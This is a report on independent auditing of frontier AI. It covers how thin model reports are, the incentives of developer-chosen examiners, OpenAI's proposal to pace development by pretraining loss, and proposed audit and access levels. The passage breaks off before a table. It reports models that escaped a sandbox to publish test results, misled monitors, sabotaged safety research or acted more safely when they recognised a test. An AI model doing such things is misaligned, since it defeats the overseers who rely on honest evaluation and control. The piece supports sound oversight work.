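# Independent evidence about frontier AI, and what happens when developers choose their own auditors

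## Why outsiders cannot check what AI developers say about their models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The same model can write prose and code, answer medical or legal questions, and operate other software for its user. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it trails the best by no more than a year on a broad set of capability tests. Developers are the companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

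Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks. Outside scientists therefore cannot afford to build a second copy to check whether it behaves as the developer describes. The developer also withholds much of what it knows about the model's training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the model's results on internal tests.

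Many people still have to act on that information. The developer's executives and board decide whether to train a larger model, use it inside the company or sell access to it. To know what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold, they rely on safety staff who may be under pressure to sign off before a launch date. Regulators need records that they can compare with a rule. Legislators often have to act before the facts are known. Acting early may produce useless or harmful laws, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma".

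Business customers and public agencies want to know how a model will behave in their own work, but few have the staff to find out. Insurers need to know how often models fail so that they can price policies. Underwriters now ask for bias-testing records and evaluation results, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), and some run their own simulated tests before they write a policy. Munich Re limits its cover for errors by AI models to $50 million, while potential liabilities are in the tens of billions or more, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. Investors also lack information about how models will behave. Anthropic acknowledged in its October 2026 filing to sell shares that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News'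 *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The general public bears the consequences of all these decisions and needs a simpler conclusion about safety from somebody with no stake in the answer.

### What a model report leaves out

Developers usually release a new model with a model report, also called a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. But in spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, according to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*. Makers of AI agents, products that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, disclose even less. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* found no internal safety results for 25 of 30 agents and no third-party testing data for 23.

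Where a report does exist, the conditions of the tests are often missing or hard to interpret. For example, OpenAI tested its model o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later gave both models a harder version that requires picking out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hit its ceiling and hidden a real gain in a dangerous skill, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress. OpenAI broke no existing standard, because SecureBio published its preferred format only after that report came out.

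In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against a list of reporting standards. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. None gave a sample question from its chemical and biological tests or a full account of how the testers got the best performance from the model. No developer stated what result would have overturned its conclusions, so readers cannot tell whether the tests could have led to a less favorable conclusion.

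A much larger survey suggests the problem is general. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to rerun the test, such as the wording of the prompt or the maximum length of an answer. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers supplied none. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and test, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations did report, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases.

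*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The fall overstates any change in behaviour because the index had revised its criteria and added new companies, but some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before. None of the 13 adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model that has already seen the answers can score well without having the skill.

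Readers have no way to notice when a developer leaves out a bad result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 did include one, a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, objects that Anthropic put this finding under a reassuring headline, and reports comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents.

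Developers also have models that the public never sees. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) is concerned with those that write research code, generate training data and evaluate other models inside the company. A fault in such a model could pass into its successors. Californian law requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, by default every three months. They file these reports privately, the law sets no minimum content, and a single adviser in the state's emergency office reviews them, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Anything more the public learns tends to come from leaks. In November 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that some internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI had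 hidden their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Nobody outside the two companies could confirm the report or rule it out.

Developers choose whether to report incidents, and the public learns of them late or not at all. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model, told to keep its test results private, had hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The news publication Transformer calculated that the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the event. Two months before the disclosure, OpenAI had publicised the same model's achievements in mathematics without mentioning any misbehaviour. The company had suspended use of the model until better safeguards were in place, though no law required it to.

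### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, so a developer can gain credit for an audit when it has commissioned something much more limited. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation running it, such as asking a model 300 virology questions and counting the right answers. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as that the model on sale is the one that took the test, or that a promised filter is switched on. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified outsider of whether claims are accurate and standards are met, using non-public evidence such as unreleased models, training records, logs, incident files and staff interviews. An auditor may run evaluations and verify dozens of claims, but must also reach an overall judgement and take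 responsibility for it.

It also matters who tests a model. A developer that tests its own model is assessing itself. A hospital group trying out a model before buying it has good reason to look for faults, but it sees only what the seller allows and seldom shares what it finds. A third party neither sells the model nor buys it. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders may have the credibility that insiders lack, but they don't have the same access. Most outside evaluators get black-box access, which means they see only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets them examine its internal workings. Some arrangements fall in between, such as when a developer lets evaluators read the reasoning steps a model writes before it answers.

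### Why publishing more would not be enough

Developers could safely publish much of the missing information described above. They can print one sample question without spoiling a test, and can easily state their test settings. They have good reason to keep other details secret. A full description of how a company monitors its models would help an intruder, or a misbehaving model, evade the monitoring. Figures on how much computing power a developer devotes to internal research would reveal its strategy and might push rivals to speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish summaries and give fuller details to regulators and trusted third parties under confidentiality agreements.

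Much of what developers do publish also takes expertise to interpret. OpenAI's report on o3 stated that the virology test was the single-answer version, but this would have meant nothing to a reader who did not know how much easier that version was. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued more broadly in 2025 that companies reported strong scores on tests of dangerous skills and then concluded that the model was safe, usually without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. Even an expert cannot confirm that a published document is complete without going through the records behind it.

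### The developers' case

Developers still do most of the testing themselves, and they have serious reasons for keeping much of it in-house. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026), the journalist Kumari noted that in-house tests let a company find weaknesses during training and fix them before release. A company's staff also know the system better than any outsider could. Some tests are also too difficult for most outsiders to run. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company prepared gpt-oss, a model that anyone may download and alter, by retraining it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Because few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment and skill for such work, OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its methods and results instead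 of repeating the tests.

Developers also worry about trade secrets. They fear that evaluators who have worked inside their offices could take what they learned to a competitor, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. One person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Outside testing also takes time, and a developer that delays a model's release by a month may lose customers to one that does not.

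Some of these arguments are stronger than others. The developer's superior knowledge is a reason to involve its engineers, but they work for a company that profits from a favourable result. Trade secrets justify keeping particular facts out of a public report, but not letting the developer decide what the report concludes. Outside testing does take time, and the delay falls hardest on companies that volunteer while others stay out, which is an argument for having everyone take part. Developers accept the principle of outside testing, though its terms remain in dispute. OpenAI lists protection against blind spots among the benefits of such testing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that in September 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

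### What a pass is worth

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the terms matter. Suppose that one model in five is unsafe and that two examiners each examine 1,000 models. Both pass 95% of the safe models, but the strict examiner passes 10% of the unsafe ones and the lenient examiner passes 70%.

| | Strict examiner | Lenient examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass (of 800) | 760 | 760 |
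| Unsafe models that pass (of 200) | 20 | 140 |
| All models that pass | 780 | 900 |
| Chance that a model with a pass is unsafe | 20 ÷ 780 = 2.6% | 140 ÷ 900 = 15.6% |

A pass is stronger evidence that a model is safe when the examiner is more likely to fail unsafe models. Before any examination, the chance that a given model is unsafe is 20%. A pass from the strict examiner cuts it to about 2.6%, while a pass from the lenient one cuts it only to about 15.6%. If an examiner passed 95% of safe models and 95% of unsafe ones, a pass would leave the chance at 20% and provide no evidence of safety.

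A deserved certificate looks the same as an undeserved one, and no one has measured how often any examiner of frontier models passes a bad model, so readers have to judge from the circumstances of the examination. The examiner may have had too little time, or used a test too easy to tell one model from another. The model may have recognised the test and behaved better because of it, which evaluators increasingly worry about. The examiner may have wanted to be hired again, or the developer may have sought out a lenient examiner, a practice known as auditor shopping.

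### Six questions to ask of any examination

The answers to six questions reveal most of these circumstances. *Audit Cards* (2025) similarly argues that evaluators should report the background and design choices of their work along with its results.

1. Who chose the examiner? An examiner who depends on the developer for the next invitation has a reason to be agreeable. At present Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own.

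2. Who paid? OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and some decline. It states that payment never depends on the result. That rules out the crudest pressure and leaves the hope of future work.

3. Who set the scope? Scope includes time. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days for testing. SecureBio cut back its plans and in the end got four, as NPR found in the nonprofit's own disclosure. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted puts the time often necessary at 20 or more.

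4. What could the examiner see? Someone with black-box access to one finished model can report on that model's answers. Such an examiner has no basis for a view on unreleased models or past incidents.

5. Who controlled publication? Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require assessors to submit their work for written approval before they publish it. The company describes this as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. The quoted clause on research publications does not limit the grounds on which it may refuse.

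6. What followed? Findings that change nothing protect nobody, however good the examiner. After the outside review of gpt-oss, OpenAI altered its retraining experiment, listed the recommendations that it had adopted and gave its reasons for rejecting the others.

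## The proposal to pace AI by a number that developers measure themselves

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies that build frontier models published an open letter about the use of AI to develop more AI. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientist of OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They warned that AI's capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The tools to slow this process did not exist, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,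 and Meta* (2026).

A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. If several companies are to slow down together, they have to agree on where to stop, and each needs a way to know that the others have stopped. In November OpenAI proposed a measure called perplexity for this purpose. So far the developers have measured it themselves.

### How perplexity works

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. To test the result, researchers take text that they kept out of training and record the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

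perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token, given the tokens before it. Researchers call the part inside the brackets log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss. Lower loss and lower perplexity are better. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

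A loss of 0.50 gives a perplexity of 1.65, and a loss of 0.45 gives 1.57. A perplexity of 1.65 means the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 1.65 equally likely options. When the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the probability that the model typically gives to the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 61% to 64%.

These scores depend on the test text. Computer code repeats the same names and phrases, so its next token is often easier to predict than the next token in a poem. The scores also depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, and the negative log probabilities add up to 125 for each. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, its model has a loss of 0.50 per token. If the other company's tokenizer splits it into 200 tokens, its model has a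 loss of 0.625 per token and looks worse. Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes this difference, if both companies use the same passage.

### What OpenAI proposed

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for this measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He published the losses of the company's models on text from its internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. OpenAI staff had been giving their models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

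Tests of particular skills go out of date quickly. GPT-4 reached the top of most tests researchers had used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, while loss has stayed informative. Pachocki also thinks that AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring models is unlikely to keep up. He therefore proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a suitable milestone was a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Reuters noted that the proposal did not settle what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

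On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They favoured basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. They argued that the test for passing the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the models, which have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Altman called this a "high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported. Altman and Brockman left open how to enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

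They also disclosed that in September OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The pause hurt OpenAI competitively, and the company did not know whether other developers were following comparable standards. Developers are outsiders to one another, so they too need independently checked evidence.

### The sevenfold acceleration

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures within two days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the losses of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the breakpoint, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. At the faster rate,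 loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the edge of the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities, in less than five months.

Loss fell unevenly over the period the slower line covers. It fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, points out that it then changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Much of the contrast therefore comes from a long plateau before 2026.

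The cause of the acceleration matters more for pacing than its exact size. The acceleration may continue if AI is now speeding up the research that produces better AI, but it may fade if OpenAI was catching up after a lull. gw (2026) argued for the second explanation in *gw's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong. gw wrote that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and cited Brockman's description of a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw did not claim to be certain, but thought METR should have included this as the default explanation. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and in smaller part to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. The published losses fit both explanations. To tell them apart, an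 outsider would need to see which improvements went into each model and whether people or AI came up with them.

Anyone with OpenAI's data can repeat METR's calculation of the two slopes, their ratio and the breakpoint. But METR had to trust that the losses were accurate, that OpenAI had tested every model in the same way, that no test text was in the training data and that the company had not left out models that would change the result. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report citing TechCrunch, noted that third parties cannot verify the scores because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

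Some of these assumptions are open to doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reported a concern that it may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer produced fewer tokens from the same text, GPT-4o and later models would look worse than they were, and part of the plateau would not be real. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole curve might come from the way OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubted this but considered it possible, because OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of text. METR's sevenfold figure accurately describes the numbers OpenAI published, but it is only as reliable as those numbers.

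### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. Faisal (2026) explained in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units.

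Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Kaplan compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on a general capability index. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
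|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3's capability score is 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their capability scores are 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic computed the capability scores with its own internal version of an index from the research group Epoch, so readers have to trust a developer for those as well. But OpenAI sold access to all four of its models, so outsiders could test their abilities directly, though they had no such way to check the losses.

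Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances made outside pretraining, which is one reason for proposing it alongside other measurements. Kaplan also objects that a limit would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Another of Kaplan's objections is that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, then advance faster once the limit rose.

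Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure. A developer close to an agreed limit would gain from making its model look weak, whereas developers today gain from making their models look strong. It could switch to a tokenizer that produces fewer tokens, which in the example above raised the loss from 0.50 to 0.625 without making the predictions worse. It could also leave code out of pretraining, so that the model scores badly on a test made of code, and then teach it to program later. Pachocki acknowledges that the line between the stages of training can blur.

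Limits on computing power would have a similar problem. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, according to IT之家, and many took far fewer. Better methods let a developer build a stronger model with the same computing power, which is why a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, preferred to base pacing on perplexity rather than computing power.

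Kaplan would combine several measures. Developers would test models' capabilities after all training is complete, test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up their research. They would also let outside auditors work inside the company, and wait before using a new model to build its successor. The combination would be harder to game than a single number, but outsiders would have more to check, and most of the evidence would still be inside the companies.

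### What it would take to confirm a score

To confirm a reported loss of 0.76, an outsider would need the model as it was at the end of pretraining, because the versions that companies sell have usually gone through reinforcement learning, which changes the probabilities they give to each token. The outsider would have to see the pretrained model's token probabilities as well as its answers, and verify that the company built its product from that same model.

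The outsider would also need a suitable test text. Microsoft has shown that two companies can share one. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies use the same tokenizer, so the scores are directly comparable. According to thezvi, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called this access a special case and suggested that companies with different tokenizers report loss per byte. But Microsoft reported its own model's score, and a company that holds the test text can train its model on it, or train the model to do badly on it. An independent examiner could avoid both problems by running the test itself and keeping the text secret.

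Even a secret text may overlap with the training data, because people copy code and prose. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.80 but has memorised a tenth of the test, so its loss on that part is close to zero. Its measured loss would be about 0.72. The false gain of 0.08 is as large as the real gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. To rule this out, the examiner would have to search the training data, which developers keep secret, or use text written after training finished.

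An examiner would find it much harder to establish that the company had no stronger model. The proposed limits apply to development, so a company could break them months before it released anything. An examiner who had confirmed one model's score would still not know the others' scores. The examiner would need a complete list of training runs and would have to check it against records of the company's computer use. METR has seen some evidence of this kind at Anthropic, which gave it test scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers for a report in November 2026. Anthropic then redacted much of that report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

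## What a full audit would require: the proposed AI Assurance Levels

An examiner would need more than a list of training runs to judge a developer's safety as a whole. In January 2026, Brundage and 47 co-authors set out what a full audit would require. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, and others work for evaluators such as METR and Transluce. These evaluators would gain work if audits became common, but they also know from experience how little developers let outsiders see.

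Under the proposal, frontier AI auditors have two tasks. They verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and they evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, such as the law, good industry practice or the company's own policies. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. Verification alone would not be enough, because a company could pass by making only trivial claims, such as that it had thought about safety before a launch.

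An audit would cover four categories of risk. Intentional misuse means using a model for cyberattacks, weapons or fraud. Unintended system behaviour ranges from an AI agent deleting critical files to a model escaping human control. Information security covers sabotage and the theft of models or users' data. Emergent social phenomena are harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

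Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. The categories covered every entry except incidents that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or caused little harm. Developers' own safety policies fully cover only information security, so an auditor who checked a company only against its own policy would leave gaps in the other three categories.

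### Why auditors would examine the whole company

An accurate audit of one model can still mislead. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor makes an "abstraction error" when they examine part of a company and draw a conclusion about all of it.

A developer runs many models, including research versions that only its staff use and variants with different safeguards for particular customers. A good audit result for the flagship product is not evidence about those. Even for the flagship, the result may no longer hold if the company gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request but supply the pieces to a user who splits it across several accounts. A company may also guard its product well but its training computers badly. Thieves who copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained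 model, could then run it without the safeguards the auditor had tested.

Auditors would therefore study a company's computing hardware and its governance alongside its models. Evidence about one helps them judge the others. If a company cannot account for how its hardware is used, it may have lost track of what its staff are doing, or it may be hiding a training run. Interviews may reveal that staff ignore a written policy that looks sound.

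### The four levels

Because no auditor can check everything, the AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, indicate how much an auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust. Auditors can find mistakes and negligence at levels 1 and 2, but they try to rule out deliberate deception only at levels 3 and 4.

| Level | Length of the audit | Rough cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
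|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon.

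At level 1, auditors study a single system for a few weeks. They can query several versions of the model, read its reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. They also interview a few key staff. They rely on the company's documents and signed statements for nearly everything else, including how it trained the model. They may conclude, for example, that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. They cannot conclude that the company has no riskier system, or that staff follow its written policies. Some other professions would not call such a limited engagement an audit.

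At level 2, auditors no longer rely mainly on the company's word. Over several months they examine one or more systems and the company's wider practices. They get partial access to the models' internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of how computing power was allocated, and information about past incidents. They also read the unredacted safety case, which is the company's structured argument that a system is safe. They rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they are auditing is the one customers use. They could then report that the tests gave the same results and that staff followed the release procedure for a particular model. Such an audit would expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. But the auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run.

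At level 3 the whole company is open to inspection for years. Auditors have white-box access to every model, may examine any decision, and follow major training runs and releases as they happen. They also compare the company's computer use with its declared projects, so they could state that no undisclosed training run above an agreed size exists. The result still depends on the monitoring equipment working, nobody having tampered with the hardware before delivery, and at least one of the auditors being honest and competent. Someone who expected the company to exploit every weakness in the audit would not rely on the result when the stakes were very high.

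Level 4 is meant to convince sceptics. Brundage and colleagues base its standard on arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. Several independently selected teams would make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and read logs that nobody can alter without being detected. Whistleblowers could earn bounties for reporting hidden computers. Auditors could then determine whether a company had kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous skills, even if it tried to cheat. Entirely new methods of evasion and undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography could still mislead them.

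Higher levels give auditors more access and set stricter rules on independence. Level 1 auditors need only disclose their conflicts of interest. At level 2, they must also wait between working for a developer and auditing it, and avoid depending on one client for their income. From level 3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit.

### Level 1 today, level 2 next

Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of early 2026 at level 1 because even the evaluators with the most access had seen so little. In the most open engagements they knew of, evaluators had queried models through the usual interface, seen some of the models' reasoning, and tested versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The evaluators had also read a few internal documents, conducted one staff interview and received private assurances on specific points. Most evaluators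 had only the same access as any customer. Some lost time to software faults and low query limits, or found that the developer had changed the model during a test. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, no outsider had assessed a developer's safety culture.

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They suggest roughly defining the leaders as companies that have, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the best. These companies will build the riskiest systems first. Reaching level 2 is also mostly a matter of organisation, because auditors need standard methods and developers need agreed ways to protect their secrets.

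Levels 3 and 4 raise a harder problem, which the proposal calls completeness. Auditors would have to show that nobody has withheld anything important, even though one employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. They would also have to monitor the company continuously, because staff can switch off a safety feature in moments. The records that would settle such questions are often among the company's most valuable secrets. People with the right skills are also scarce. The authors estimate that only a few hundred work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI.

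### What auditors would need to see

A model's outputs are the simplest evidence, but auditors who see only outputs can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts. An auditor who asks 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it. An auditor who can see the probability of each token can calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear.

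Reasoning traces can help show whether a model failed a test because it lacked the skill or because it held back. With access to the internals, auditors can also study activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a request. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers that correlate with honest or dishonest answers. Auditors can also fine-tune the model, giving it a short round of extra training on chosen examples. If this brings out a dangerous skill, the model's safety training had only hidden that skill.

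Other evidence comes from the company's files. Training records suggest which dangerous subjects a model may have learned, and records of computer use may point to an undeclared model. System logs show how a product behaved in use and when somebody changed it. Board minutes, approval emails and release checklists can show who knew about a risk and who accepted it. Auditors can also ask staff in interviews whether they keep to the procedures when a launch is running late.

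The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to fill the gap and matches them to standards that the code mentions. Each level includes everything in the one before.

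| Access level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Outputs, reasoning traces, versions without safety training | System prompt, list of safeguards, statements about internal tests | Best practice |
| AL2, grey-box | Token probabilities, fine-tuning | Methods of the internal tests, settings of the product | State of the art |
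| AL3, white-box | Activations and other internals | Full internal test reports, detailed breakdown of the training data | More innovative |

Evaluators would have at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within developers' reach, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle those that remain. They class it as the state of the art because companies have already provided fine-tuning, token probabilities and control over sampling settings. But their examples come from separate arrangements, and no company appears to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires.

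These access levels do not correspond to the assurance levels with the same numbers. A developer could grant AL3 access to one model and fall far short of AAL-3, because the evaluators would have seen nothing of its other models or its management. The basic terms are also unsettled: Brundage and colleagues list reasoning traces under grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues list them under black-box. Readers therefore cannot tell from a developer's report of "black-box access" whether the evaluators saw any reasoning.

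### The case for white-box access

Recent models can often tell when they are being tested, and some behave better when they do. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this makes black-box tests unreliable evidence about deception. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3, which ordinary black-box access would not have allowed. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 mentioned a possible test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

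Reading a model's reasoning does not solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found unstated awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same tools as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need them.

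Apollo Research earns its income from such evaluations and wrote the piece with AVERI, so its support for the January proposal is not independent. But the developers took part in the experiments or ran them, and the results show that a model can look safer under test than it is. The results don't show how often white-box methods would miss the same behaviour. Outside evaluators had little chance to find out, because as of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, none had piloted white-box access on a model whose weights the developer keeps private.

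### What could leak

Deeper access gives outsiders more to lose or steal. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) matched types of access to the harms each could enable. They wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and drew on the views of 39 experts. They rated a risk high where the access is a main route to the harm, medium where it makes the harm considerably easier, and low where it contributes little. The table shows part of their matrix, and a dash marks a risk they considered not applicable.

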